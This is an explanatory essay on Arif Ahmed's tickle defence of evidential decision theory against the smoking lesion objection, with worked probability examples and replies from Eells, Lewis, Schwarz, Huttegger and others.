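# Arif Ahmed's tickle defence of evidential decision theory in the smoking lesion problem

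## What is the smoking lesion problem, and why is it held against evidential decision theory?

The smoking lesion problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given her beliefs and desires. It concerns a person who thinks that smoking is a sign of cancer but not a cause of it. Philosophers use it mainly as an objection to evidential decision theory (EDT), the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news. Smoking looks like bad news to her, so EDT seems to recommend that she give up something she enjoys and believes to be harmless. Under the rival view, causal decision theory (CDT), one should choose the act with the best expected effects and ignore whatever the act merely indicates, so she may smoke.

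In *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), the Cambridge philosopher Arif Ahmed defends EDT against this objection and several others. He argues against the widely held idea that a rational agent needs causal knowledge to choose well. Ahmed accepts that causal relations exist, but argues that believing in them is of no use in making decisions. The smoking lesion is a difficult case for his position because it looks like an everyday choice in which only the difference between a cause and a symptom matters. His reply is a version of the "tickle defence", the argument that an agent who knows her own desires and beliefs learns nothing more about the lesion from her choice.

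### Susan's choice

On page 90 of the book, Ahmed poses the problem of whether Susan should smoke. She believes that smoking and lung cancer go together because a lesion tends to cause both. Among people who have the lesion, she thinks, smokers get cancer no more often than non-smokers, and the same is true among people who lack it. The lesion therefore "screens off" smoking from cancer, meaning that once you know whether someone has the lesion, learning that she smokes gives you no further information about her chance of cancer. Susan would rather smoke than not, whether or not she is going to get cancer.

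Smoking does cause lung cancer, but in both theories what it is rational for an agent to do depends on her beliefs, even if they are false. Susan's belief was also once a serious hypothesis. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* recounts that after the high cancer rates among smokers became widely known in the 1950s, tobacco companies promoted the idea that some genetic disposition caused both the desire to smoke and the disease. The philosopher Reuben Stern accordingly names a version of the case "Big Tobacco's Dream". The problem was already a well-known counterexample, under the name "Fisher's smoking gene problem", by the time of the dissertation *Rational Decision Theory* (1983). Susan comes from Egan's *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (2005), whose wording Ahmed follows closely.

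Nearly everyone who considers the case thinks that Susan should smoke. She either has the lesion or doesn't, and nothing she does now will change that. In both cases, smoking gives her some pleasure and leaves her risk of cancer unchanged. Smoking therefore "dominates" abstaining, meaning that it is better in every state the world might be in.

Dominance arguments, however, are reliable only where the states are in some sense independent of the acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass the exam or fail it, so she had better not study. This is a bad argument, because studying makes passing more likely. The two theories differ on what kind of independence is needed. A causal decision theorist requires only that the act has no influence on the state. Ahmed holds, as Paul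 Weirich (2015) notes in a review of the book, that the state must be *evidentially* independent of the act, meaning that performing the act must be no evidence about the state. Susan's smoking has no influence on the lesion, but it does appear to be evidence of it, so a defender of EDT can consistently reject the dominance argument as it stands.

The evidential decision theorist cannot so easily reject the verdict. Egan invites readers to set their theories aside, imagine being Susan, and ask whether they would think themselves irrational for smoking. Most people, it seems, would not. The objection draws its force more from that judgement about the case than from any principle that might be used to derive it.

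### How the two theories score her options

Ahmed later summed up EDT's advice in *Evidential Decision Theory* as "Do what you most want to learn that you will do." Gallow writes in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* that CDT's advice is to improve the world you find yourself in, whereas EDT's is to give yourself good news about it.

Both slogans have exact versions. Each theory scores an act by averaging the values of its possible outcomes, and each weights those values by probabilities, understood as the agent's own degrees of confidence. Let A be an act and let S₁ to Sₙ be the states the world might be in, exactly one of which obtains. Write u(A & S) for the value to the agent of doing A when the state is S. EDT's score for the act is

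V(A) = P(S₁ | A) × u(A & S₁) + … + P(Sₙ | A) × u(A & Sₙ)

where P(S | A) is the probability of the state *given* the act, that is, P(S & A) divided by P(A). CDT's score, where the act cannot affect which of the states obtains, is

U(A) = P(S₁) × u(A & S₁) + … + P(Sₙ) × u(A & Sₙ)

EDT and CDT differ only in the weights. EDT weights each state by its probability given the act, so Susan considers how likely the lesion is if she smokes and how likely it is if she abstains. CDT uses the same probability for both acts, namely the one she gives the lesion before supposing either. There are several precise versions of CDT, but they agree about Susan. Ahmed works with one close to David Lewis's, in which each state is a full hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does.

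Some invented numbers illustrate how the theories can lead to different choices. Suppose smoking is worth +10 to Susan and cancer −100. Her probability for having the lesion is 0.5, which rises to 0.82 given that she smokes and falls to 0.18 given that she abstains. The probability of cancer is 0.6 with the lesion and 0.1 without it, whether or not she smokes. If she smokes, her expected value is 10 − 60 = −50 with the lesion and 10 − 10 = 0 without it. Abstaining is worth 10 less in each case.

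| | Lesion | No lesion | EDT score | CDT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −50 | 0 | −41 | −25 |
| Abstain | −60 | −10 | −19 | −35 |

EDT's score for smoking is 0.82 × (−50) + 0.18 × 0 = −41, and its score for abstaining is 0.18 × (−60) + 0.82 × (−10) = −19. CDT uses a probability of 0.5 throughout, which gives −25 for smoking and −35 for abstaining. Applied naively, then, EDT recommends that Susan abstain, while CDT recommends that she smoke.

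CDT's margin of 10 is the pleasure of smoking, and it would be 10 whatever probability Susan gave to the lesion, because CDT applies the same weights to both rows. In EDT's calculation, supposing that she smokes raises her probability of cancer from 0.19 to 0.51, which lowers the score for smoking by 32 points, and the pleasure of smoking adds 10. With these values, EDT favours abstaining whenever her probability for the lesion is more than 0.2 higher if she smokes than if she abstains. Here the difference is 0.64. If the two probabilities were equal, EDT's scores would be the same as CDT's and there would be no objection to answer. The objection therefore depends on the figures 0.82 and 0.18. Such figures might come from a survey of smokers and non-smokers, but the formula requires Susan's own probabilities, given everything she knows.

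Suppose for now that the figures are right. EDT then evaluates Susan's options exactly as it would if she thought that smoking *caused* cancer and raised the risk from 19 to 51 per cent. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* makes this point with a toy example (smoking scores −7, abstaining −2) and then asks what abstaining is supposed to achieve. Susan cares about whether she gets cancer, and much less, if at all, about whether she has evidence that she will. By abstaining, she gives up the pleasure of smoking to avoid the evidence, without reducing her risk of cancer.

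David Lewis called this "an irrational policy of managing the news", and the phrase has stuck to EDT. Egan uses the case to charge EDT with endorsing both an irrational act, since it would be irrational for Susan to abstain, and an irrational policy, that of preferring acts with good evidential value to acts with good expected effects. The policy charge seems to me the weaker, at least on its own, because a convinced evidentialist will reply that following this policy is what she thinks rationality is. The charge needs a clear case of the policy going wrong, and Susan's is supposed to be that case.

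### Newcomb's problem and the turn to medicine

The dispute between EDT and CDT began with a stranger case, Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb, who devised it. You face two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one. You may take only the opaque box or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already forecast your choice. If the predictor forecast that you would take only the opaque box, it put $1,000,000 inside. Otherwise, it left that box empty.

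| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes leaves you $1,000 better off in each column, and your choice can't alter the contents, so CDT recommends taking both. But taking one box is excellent evidence that the million is there. If you are 95 per cent confident in the predictor and value only money, EDT assigns an expected value of $950,000 to taking one box and $51,000 to taking both. A Newcomb problem is any decision in which an act is evidence of a good or bad state that it does not cause, so that EDT and CDT disagree. Susan's choice appears to be one, with the lesion in place of the prediction.

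Philosophers still disagree about whether to take one box or two in Newcomb's problem. One-boxers point out that people who take one box nearly always get a million dollars. Two-boxers answer that the million was already there, so those people would have had a thousand dollars more if they had taken both boxes. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) counts fifty-seven years of debate without a consensus. A causal decision theorist who cites Newcomb's problem against EDT will therefore persuade mostly people who already agree, and Ahmed doesn't, since he would take one box.

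Most philosophers' intuitions about Susan's case go against EDT. *Egan and Agents*, a paper on how EDT might cope with Egan's examples, says that medical cases allow "a more confident verdict" than Nozick's and that philosophers usually count them in favour of CDT. In *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a blog post on Ahmed's book, Schwarz writes that almost everyone thinks abstaining is the wrong advice. These are philosophers' impressions of what other philosophers think, which is weaker evidence than a survey, but Ahmed shares the impression and agrees that the advice is wrong. Even Egan, whose paper attacks causal decision theory, treats the case against EDT as settled.

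The agreement is striking because the one-boxer's best argument, that one-boxers fare better on average, applies just as well to abstainers. In the illustration above, 19 per cent of abstainers get cancer, compared with 51 per cent of smokers, yet hardly anybody takes this as a reason for Susan to abstain. That is why medical cases matter so much. If they really have the structure of Newcomb's problem, EDT fails in a setting where its defenders can't claim that intuitions differ or that the set-up is too outlandish to judge.

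### What Ahmed's fourth chapter sets out to do

At the start of chapter 4, "Realistic cases", Ahmed calls Newcomb's problem, the case of the boxes, a "science-fictional situation" that no real person will ever face. He then asks whether any realistic cases support the causalist better, and in particular whether EDT gives plainly bad advice in any of them. He works through remedial, medical, economic and psychological cases, with Susan's among the medical ones, and ends with the Prisoners' Dilemma, in which two people must each decide separately whether to cooperate.

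Ahmed thinks EDT and CDT sometimes disagree outside science fiction, and his defence of EDT doesn't require otherwise. According to *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, he rejects most of the proposed cases but accepts some versions of the Prisoners' Dilemma, where the other player is enough like you that your cooperating is evidence that they will cooperate. EDT recommends cooperation there and CDT recommends defection, but neither answer is obviously wrong, so the disagreement does EDT no harm. A realistic case in which the two disagree and EDT is obviously wrong would be very damaging, and the smoking lesion is the most famous candidate.

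Ahmed's underlying argument is from simplicity. EDT uses only an agent's probabilities and values, while CDT also uses her beliefs about what depends causally on what. Ahmed thinks decision theory should leave out these causal beliefs if including them never improves its advice. In *Reading Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Schwarz disputes some of the detail. He thinks CDT looks laborious partly because Ahmed starts from a notion of preference that suits EDT. But he accepts that EDT is conceptually simpler and that this counts somewhat in its favour.

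The restriction to realistic cases is more open to dispute. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Weirich insists that a decision theory should handle every possible decision problem, realistic or not. Schwarz thinks it matters little whether Newcomb problems could easily arise, as long as we clearly understand what one would involve. Neal goes further and describes versions of the box problem that need only today's technology and a predictor just accurate enough for the two theories to conflict. Neal argues that the rational choice in them is to take both boxes. If any of them is right, answering every objection to EDT from realistic cases would still leave other objections unanswered.

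For Susan's case, however, the demand for realism is fair. Causal decision theorists turned to medicine because it offered something more realistic than a mysterious predictor, and Susan's case serves that purpose only if it is realistic throughout. It therefore has to explain how the lesion gets Susan to smoke, rather than just stipulate that it "tends to cause smoking".

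## How does Ahmed conclude that Susan should smoke?

The most natural explanation is that the lesion causes an urge to smoke, and people who feel the urge tend to act on it. But Susan can notice the urge before she decides. If she feels it, she already has reason to think that she has the lesion, and smoking would give her no further evidence of it. If she doesn't feel it, she has reason to think that she doesn't have the lesion, and smoking wouldn't change that. This is the tickle defence, where the "tickle" is the urge. In *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, Schwarz presents it as the standard reply to the objection, and Ahmed endorses it.

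### Eells's original argument

Ahmed took the argument from the philosopher Ellery Eells, who developed it in 1981 and at greater length in *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982). Eells argues there that EDT gives the right advice in all the supposed counterexamples, and that CDT gives the same advice. He thought that one should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and that EDT, properly applied, recommends this. Ahmed accepts Eells's argument about Susan but not his conclusion about Newcomb's problem.

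Eells argues that if two rational people have exactly the same beliefs and desires, the same act is rational for both, even if only one of them has the lesion. The lesion can therefore affect what a rational person does only by affecting what she believes or wants. In a passage that Neal quotes, Eells concludes that a lesion of this kind may change a rational person's beliefs and desires, but not the rule by which she decides.

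The second step is that a rational agent knows her own beliefs and desires. Let R be a complete description of those that bear on her decision. If the lesion can reach her act only by way of R, and she already knows R, then her act has nothing to add:

P(lesion | smoke & R) = P(lesion | abstain & R)

R "screens off" the act from the lesion, just as the lesion screens off smoking from cancer.

Because R covers all the relevant beliefs and desires, the argument doesn't depend on a distinct sensation. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) explains that a tickle may not always be available, but a "metatickle" is, according to Eells. In one later version, the metatickle comes from watching oneself deliberate. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, describes an agent who works out EDT's scores, leans towards an act, recalculates in light of that leaning, and repeats this until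 nothing changes. Eells held that by then her acts will no longer be evidence of anything she thinks they don't cause.

Sobel objects to this version because the agent may reach that point with the wrong beliefs. Suppose you are in a cinema and would like some popcorn, but are nearly sure that it has sold out. You also believe that a subliminal signal flashes on the screen only when there is popcorn, and that you will go to the lobby only if the signal prompts you to. Going would then be excellent evidence of popcorn, so EDT favours going. As you become more confident that you will go, you also become more confident that there is popcorn. Eventually, going would give you no new evidence, but only because your own deliberation has led you to expect popcorn.

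Susan can't go wrong in this way, because smoking is better for her whether or not she has the lesion, while going to the lobby is worth it only if there is popcorn. Once her act is no longer evidence about the lesion, EDT recommends smoking however likely she thinks she is to have it.

### Ahmed's two premises

Ahmed states the argument in general terms in section 4.3 of his book, so that it also covers other medical cases. In Susan's case, the "undesirable event" is the lesion, the "dominant" option is smoking and the "dominated" option is abstaining. The argument is as follows, with his numbering.

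- **(4.7) Mental causation.** The undesirable event brings about the dominant option only by acting on the desires and beliefs that the agent has before she decides.
- **(4.8) Transparency.** She knows enough about those desires and beliefs that taking the dominated option would be no further evidence about them.
- **(4.9) Conclusion.** She therefore treats neither option as evidence about the undesirable event.

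One of Ahmed's two reasons for the premise of mental causation is that it describes a familiar kind of process. Smoking itself is thought to strengthen the desire to smoke by activating the brain's reward pathway, and something similar may be true of many addictive drugs. A lesion that affected desire would be another physical condition that changes what people want.

His other reason is that, in a realistic case, people with the lesion smoke more than people without it, even if they have never heard of it. Those who haven't heard of it have no reason to treat smoking as a sign of cancer, so they would make the same choice under EDT as under CDT. The lesion therefore can't be making them smoke by changing which theory they follow. Neal replies that this argument wouldn't apply to a story in which everyone knows the facts, a possibility that matters most for the comparison with Newcomb's problem.

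Ahmed's argument for transparency draws on the philosopher Paul Horwich. Decision theory tells an agent what to do given her beliefs and desires, so she seemingly can't apply it without knowing what they are. Schwarz disputes this, and Ahmed offers a weaker premise for readers who doubt that people know their own beliefs and desires so well.

The word "enough" in (4.8) matters because Susan has to know roughly how strong her urge is, as well as that she has one. Suppose the lesion tends to produce strong urges, and people with strong urges smoke more often than people with weak ones. If Susan knows only that she has *some* urge, finding herself smoking would suggest that the urge is strong, and so that she has the lesion.

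### Why the act is no longer evidence

The step from the premises to the conclusion is a short piece of probability theory. Suppose, to keep it simple, that the urge is either present or absent. If the lesion affects smoking only through the urge, then among people who feel the urge, those with the lesion are no more likely to smoke than those without it:

P(smoke | urge & lesion) = P(smoke | urge & no lesion)

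The probability of smoking given the urge alone is a weighted average of these two figures. Since they are equal, it equals them too. Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for reversing a conditional probability, then gives

P(lesion | smoke & urge) = P(lesion | urge) × P(smoke | urge & lesion) ÷ P(smoke | urge)

The last two terms are the same number, so they cancel, leaving

P(lesion | smoke & urge) = P(lesion | urge)

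The same reasoning works for abstaining, provided that some people who feel the urge smoke and some don't. The first equation comes from mental causation. Transparency lets Susan treat the urge as known when she calculates EDT's scores.

Susan cares about cancer rather than the lesion, so the argument needs one more step. She believes that once the lesion is taken into account, smoking makes no difference to the risk of cancer. If the urge makes no difference either, then an act that leaves the probability of the lesion unchanged also leaves the probability of cancer unchanged. The 1982 book assumed that common causes in general screen off their effects from one another in this way. Eells and Sober, in *Common Causes and Decision Theory* (1986), defend EDT without that assumption, relying instead on the nature of rational deliberation. The general assumption matters little in Susan's case,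 because she already believes that the lesion screens off smoking from cancer.

The invented figures from the first illustration show how this works. There, half of the population had the lesion, and its probability was 0.82 for smokers and 0.18 for abstainers. Now suppose that the urge has probability 0.9 with the lesion and 0.1 without it, and that smoking has probability 0.9 with the urge and 0.1 without it. In a population of 1,000, the lesion would be distributed like this:

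| | Smokers with the lesion | Abstainers with the lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Feel the urge | 405 of 450 (90%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Feel no urge | 5 of 50 (10%) | 45 of 450 (10%) |
| Everyone | 410 of 500 (82%) | 90 of 500 (18%) |

The bottom row has the original figures, which made smoking look like bad news. They are correct if all you know about someone is whether she smokes. But in each upper row, smokers and abstainers have the lesion equally often. The rates differ in the bottom row because most smokers feel the urge and most abstainers don't.

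Susan knows which of the upper rows she is in. If she feels the urge, her probability for the lesion is 0.9 whether or not she smokes, so her probability of cancer is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55 either way. With smoking worth +10 and cancer −100, the expected value of smoking is 10 − 55 = −45 and that of abstaining is −55.

She may instead find that she has no urge and still prefer to smoke, perhaps because she likes the company of smokers. She then assigns a probability of 0.1 to having the lesion and 0.15 to getting cancer.

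| | Score for smoking | Score for abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Susan feels the urge | −45 | −55 |
| Susan feels no urge | −5 | −15 |

EDT recommends smoking in both cases, by a margin of 10, the value of the pleasure. Noticing the urge is bad news for Susan, since it raises her probability of cancer from 0.35 to 0.55. But she notices it before she chooses, and abstaining won't lower that probability.

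The screening off doesn't have to be perfect. Susan could have doubts about how the lesion works, or about the exact strength of her urge, and EDT would still recommend smoking as long as smoking raised her probability for the lesion by less than the threshold of 0.2. The margin for error shrinks as cancer gets worse relative to the pleasure of smoking. If cancer were worth −1,000 instead of −100, an increase of more than 0.02 would make EDT recommend abstaining. Ahmed works out such thresholds for several of his cases because a realistic agent is rarely certain of the premises.

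### Van Fraassen's variant

Bas van Fraassen suggested a way for the lesion to bypass Susan's desires. His original example was a Prisoners' Dilemma, which Sobel reports from the second edition of Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1983). Each prisoner thinks that he might fail to carry out his decision, and that whatever interferes with him is likely to interfere with the other prisoner in the same way. So even if he knows what he has decided, what he does is still evidence of what the other will do.

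In the medical version, the lesion affects whether an intention to smoke succeeds. Suppose that people who intend to smoke always do so if they have the lesion, and fail half the time if they don't. Susan feels the urge to smoke, and nine in ten people with the urge form the intention. Among people with the urge, the probability of having the lesion is about 0.95 for those who end up smoking and 0.62 for those who don't. The difference is more than 0.2, so EDT again seems to recommend abstaining, with an expected utility of about −41, against −47 for smoking. Knowing her own desires doesn't help Susan, because the remaining evidence comes from what happens after she has made up her mind.

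Ahmed answers in a footnote on page 92 that this misdescribes Susan's options. If an intention to smoke might fail, she can only choose to *try* to smoke. Success may be evidence of the lesion, but trying is not, because the lesion influences whether she tries only through the urge, which she already knows about. With the same figures, trying succeeds 95 per cent of the time, so it scores 9.5 − 55 = −45.5, against −55 for not trying, and under EDT she should try. Schwarz has doubts about other parts of the defence but thinks this reply is right.

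Eells dealt with the difficulty differently. Armendt (1988) explains in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* that Eells and the philosopher Elliott Sober assumed an agent's slips are random with respect to the outcome she cares about. They reasoned that an agent who expects to end up doing whatever fits the outcome, regardless of what she decides, has no use for a theory of rational choice. They added that the more biased the slips are, the less appropriate it is to apply such a theory.

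Armendt accepts the point about the extreme case, but objects that slips can be biased without making anyone's act inevitable, as in the figures above. Susan's decision makes a great difference to whether she smokes, so it would be odd to say that decision theory doesn't apply to her, but the bias is large enough to reverse EDT's advice. Ahmed's reply is better because it requires no assumption about slips. It requires only that a decision theory should evaluate what the agent can settle by deciding, which is a reasonable demand of CDT too.

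### Does the defence explain why she should smoke?

On page 99, Ahmed remarks that an agent who can sense whether she has the urge isn't in a real smoking lesion situation, meaning one that could show whether EDT or CDT is correct. This follows from his argument. If Susan knows about her urge, smoking is no evidence of the lesion or of cancer, so she doesn't face a Newcomb problem. CDT also uses her updated probability of 0.9 for the lesion, so on both theories smoking scores −45, abstaining scores −55, and she should smoke.

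The defence therefore removes a counterexample to EDT if its premises are true, but the case doesn't support EDT over CDT. A causal decision theorist who wants to keep using the case has to change it so that one of the premises fails, and then show that Susan should still smoke in the altered version.

Neal finds the defence "perhaps too clever". He doubts that it explains why nearly everyone thinks Susan should smoke. He suggests that people may be applying CDT intuitively, and that the tickle defence may be an attempt to remove causality from their reasoning after the fact.

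He may well be right about the psychology. Ahmed doesn't mention an urge when he describes the case, yet readers don't ask whether Susan feels one before concluding that she should smoke. They think instead that abstaining won't protect her. But readers who hear of a lesion that "tends to cause smoking" may well picture a craving without being told to, so their quick agreement doesn't show why they agree.

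However, a defence of EDT against this objection doesn't need to explain the intuition. The objection was that EDT gives Susan the wrong advice, so it fails if the advice is right, regardless of how people recognise this. Similarly, a theory of valid argument doesn't have to describe how people spot fallacies. EDT also doesn't need causal beliefs as a separate input. Susan's belief about how the lesion works is causal, but EDT uses only its implication that, among people with her urge, smokers and abstainers are equally likely to have the lesion. She could have learned that from a survey without any view about what causes what.

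Neal's doubt is more serious when the premises of the defence fail. If people think Susan should smoke because smoking does her no harm, they should think the same when she can't detect the urge, or when the lesion works in some other way. In those cases EDT may recommend that she abstain, and Ahmed could no longer answer that the two theories agree.

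## What if Susan does not know her own desires?

David Lewis raised this difficulty in 1981. He granted that the tickle defence works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge, but thought decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational. He described someone who "cannot quite tell the strengths of his beliefs and desires before he acts" (quoted in Huttegger 2023, *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*). Such a person may learn how strong his desire was only by seeing what he does. Ahmed's premise of transparency is then false of him, and his act is evidence of whatever caused the desire.

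### Does choosing well require knowing what you want?

Ahmed, following Horwich, holds that nobody could apply decision theory without knowing her own beliefs and desires. In *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, Schwarz calls this "just confused". An agent who doesn't know her utilities, the numbers that measure how much she values each outcome, may be unable to work out which act has the highest expected utility given her actual beliefs and desires. But the theory requires only that she choose that act. She might do so reliably without knowing what her beliefs and desires are, as a fluent speaker follows rules of grammar she couldn't state.

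Schwarz adds that Ahmed's own account of belief and desire supports the same conclusion. Earlier in the book, Ahmed uses a theorem of Ethan Bolker's to derive an agent's beliefs and desires from her preferences, and treats them as a kind of summary of those preferences. The theorem shows that if someone's preferences are consistent in certain ways, we can describe her as assigning probabilities and values and preferring whatever scores higher. Her preferences can be consistent in these ways even if she doesn't know the probabilities or the values.

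Huttegger sides with Horwich here, and cites a remark that the philosopher Robert Stalnaker made about game theory. Stalnaker found it unclear how people could act on their beliefs without introspective access to them. He added that this access needn't be conscious, because if beliefs can be unconscious, so can beliefs about beliefs. Susan might therefore register her urge without being able to put it into words. This fairly answers the objection that unconscious desires immediately refute transparency, but it doesn't show that every desire that moves her comes with a belief about that desire. Schwarz's agent is moved by a desire without having such a belief.

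Huttegger also answers Lewis directly, arguing that any theory of rational choice requires more than some people can manage. CDT, for instance, requires them to weigh hypotheses about what causes what, which may be too hard. He thinks we should compare the best versions of EDT and CDT, as used by agents who can follow them, and treat human limitations as a separate issue.

The parallel with CDT is not exact. CDT may give poor advice to someone with poor causal beliefs, but the advice makes sense given those beliefs. Susan correctly believes that abstaining won't protect her, yet EDT may still recommend it merely because she can't tell whether she has the urge to smoke. Lewis wanted to know whether a partly rational agent's methods would lead him to the right choice, and in this case CDT would lead Susan to it.

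Still, Horwich's point helps Ahmed more than Schwarz allows. If Susan works out EDT's scores before choosing, she has to put in some figure for how much she wants to smoke, and that figure may be wrong. But if her choice depends only on the figure, and she knows what it is, she learns nothing further about the urge from her act. An inaccurate estimate screens off the act from the lesion just as well as an accurate one would. The defence faces a problem only if the urge also affects her choice in some way not reflected in her estimate.

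### How accurate must Susan's introspection be?

We can use the invented figures from the earlier illustrations to see how much trouble this causes. In those figures, lesion and urge go together in nine people out of ten, and so do urge and smoking. Suppose Susan examines her feelings and forms an opinion about whether she has the urge, and this opinion is right with probability p. Whether she smokes depends on the urge itself, not on her opinion about it.

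If she reads "urge", EDT's scores are as follows.

| Accuracy (p) | Probability of lesion if she smokes | Probability of lesion if she abstains | Score for smoking | Score for abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.18 | −41.0 | −19.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.50 | −44.5 | −35.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.83 | −45.0 | −51.7 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | −45.0 | −55.0 |

The figures match those of the original objection when Susan's reading of her own urge has an accuracy of 0.5, which makes it uninformative, and those of the tickle defence when it is perfectly accurate. EDT's advice changes from abstaining to smoking at an accuracy of about 0.963. By symmetry, the threshold is the same if she reads "no urge".

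Being right about her urge nine times out of ten is not accurate enough for the tickle defence to work for Susan. Consider 100 people who judge, with that accuracy, that they have the urge. Ninety of them have it, of whom 81 smoke and nine abstain. Ten don't have it, of whom one smokes and nine abstain. So half of the abstainers are wrong about the urge, compared with only one in 82 of the smokers. For Susan, abstaining would be welcome evidence that she was wrong about the urge and probably doesn't have the lesion, so EDT recommends it. CDT does not take this evidence into account and recommends smoking, which it values at −41, against −51 for abstaining. Because the two theories disagree, Susan faces a real Newcomb problem.

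The accuracy she needs depends on the other figures. If cancer were worth −1,000 instead of −100, she would need an accuracy of about 0.997. If smoking were less closely tied to the urge, with a probability of 0.7 for those who feel it and 0.3 for those who don't, an accuracy of 0.9 would be enough. Ahmed's premise requires Susan to know "enough" about her desires, which can be a great deal when the outcome is so grave. A smoker can plausibly tell with this accuracy whether she craves a cigarette, but it is much less plausible that she can tell a fairly strong craving from a very strong one.

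### Ahmed's argument from a weaker premise

On pages 96 to 99 of the book, Ahmed tries to rely on less self-knowledge. He argues by reductio, assuming what he wants to refute and deriving a contradiction. In Schwarz's reconstruction, the assumption is that, under EDT, Susan should abstain because smoking would be bad news. Ahmed then supposes she knows that smoking is worse news than abstaining, and that this will be her reason if she abstains.

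Suppose Susan abstains. She learns only that she avoided smoking because it would have been bad news. That may show that she is inclined to follow EDT, but people with and without the lesion could equally well be so inclined, so she learns nothing about the lesion. And if abstaining is no evidence about the lesion, smoking can't be either. Her present probability for the lesion is an average of its probabilities given each act, so if one of them equals the average, the other must too. Smoking is therefore not bad news, which contradicts the assumption.

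This argument is attractive because Susan needn't know how strong her urge is, only why she would abstain. Schwarz isn't sure he follows all of it, but he describes a case it doesn't cover.

In Ahmed's "Smoking Lesion 2", you believe that a gene causes cancer and, separately, an overwhelming desire to smoke. Carriers want to smoke so much that they would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. Everyone else has a weak desire at most. You are in this second group, but you have no way of telling. Smoking would give you a little pleasure, but avoiding cancer matters far more to you.

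Suppose smoking is worth 200 to carriers and 10 to you, half the population carries the gene, and the other figures are as before. If everybody follows EDT, all the carriers smoke and nobody else does. Smoking would then prove that you were a carrier, so under EDT it scores 10 − 60 = −50 for you, against −10 for abstaining, and abstaining is better. Under CDT, smoking scores −25 and abstaining −35, so smoking is better.

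Ahmed's reductio doesn't apply, because Susan doesn't know that smoking is bad news on balance. For a carrier it is good news, scoring 140 against −10, and for all she knows she is a carrier. Abstaining also reveals that her desire was weak enough to resist.

Schwarz isn't fully convinced that the story is coherent, but it seems to be, since everyone in it can follow EDT, believe that they do, and still produce the correlation. Their ignorance of their own desires is hard to believe, though. Schwarz points out that many popular psychological theories say that people act on desires they don't know about. That is easier to accept of a buried resentment than of a craving for cigarettes that outweighs the desire to avoid cancer, and someone without such a craving would surely notice its absence. The craving has to be that strong to defeat the reductio, which makes it harder to overlook.

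That doesn't trouble Schwarz, who thinks a coherent case is enough, but it makes Smoking Lesion 2 much less effective against Ahmed's narrower claim about realistic cases.

### Can deliberation reveal the desire?

In another reply (pp. 104–105), Ahmed suggests that if Susan doesn't know about her desire at the outset, she will discover it by deliberating. As she comes to a decision, she becomes confident that she will smoke and infers that she probably has the urge. By the time she acts, smoking gives her no further evidence that she will get cancer.

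Schwarz objects that the news comes either too late to guide Susan's choice or not at all. Once she is certain that she will smoke, she learns nothing from smoking, but she has already made up her mind. EDT can no longer score abstaining, because the score uses probabilities *given* that she abstains, and these are undefined for an act that she is certain not to perform. If she is less than certain, smoking is still evidence that she has the lesion. For example, if she has no introspective access and is 99 per cent confident that she will smoke, her probability for the lesion has risen to about 0.81. But it would still be 0.82 if she smoked and 0.18 if she abstained, so abstaining is still the better choice under EDT.

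This reply assumes that deliberation changes only how likely she thinks each act is, not the figures 0.82 and 0.18. The philosopher Brian Skyrms and, later, Huttegger have modelled deliberation in which those figures also change, because the agent is learning about her own attitudes. Their models concern Newcomb's problem, but they carry over to Susan. In Skyrms's model, she becomes more confident that she will choose whichever act EDT currently scores higher, and the gap between the two figures shrinks to nothing as she approaches certainty about what she will do. If she starts out undecided, she leans towards abstaining, and the gap narrows until it reaches 0.2. The scores are then equal, so she remains inclined to abstain but never becomes sure. Huttegger replaces the assumption about the gap with one on which it keeps closing for as long as she deliberates, even when the scores are equal.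 It then falls below 0.2, smoking scores higher, and she ends up certain that she will smoke. This requires her deliberation to keep producing information until her beliefs and desires account for nearly everything that her act indicates about the lesion. Huttegger expects this of an agent who acts with "integrity", meaning that her choice rests purely on her beliefs, her desires and the decision rule she considers correct. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* extends his framework.

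Huttegger has good reason to let the gap keep closing after the scores tie, since Susan may still have more to learn. But his model assumes introspective access, which Lewis's agent lacks. If Susan can't find the urge by looking for it, more reflection may not uncover it. Huttegger accepts that deliberation doesn't always generate information, but he replies that an agent who expects hidden factors to influence her choice is in an awkward position under CDT too, and that a causal decision theorist in that position "may choose correctly for the wrong reasons". That is still better than choosing incorrectly, as EDT would have her do.

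### Agents that cannot read their own utility function

A computer program can be designed so that it cannot tell what its own desires are. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, model the smoking lesion in this way. In their version, the lesion determines which of two utility functions an agent has. One values smoking at $1,000 and the other at −$1. Agents with different utility functions run different decision procedures, and an agent cannot inspect her own procedure to see which it is. Survival is worth $1,000,000, and cancer affects 99 per cent of those with the lesion and 1 per cent of those without. An EDT agent abstains. A CDT agent smokes, as does an agent who follows the paper's own theory, on which she should ask what output of her decision procedure would have the best results.

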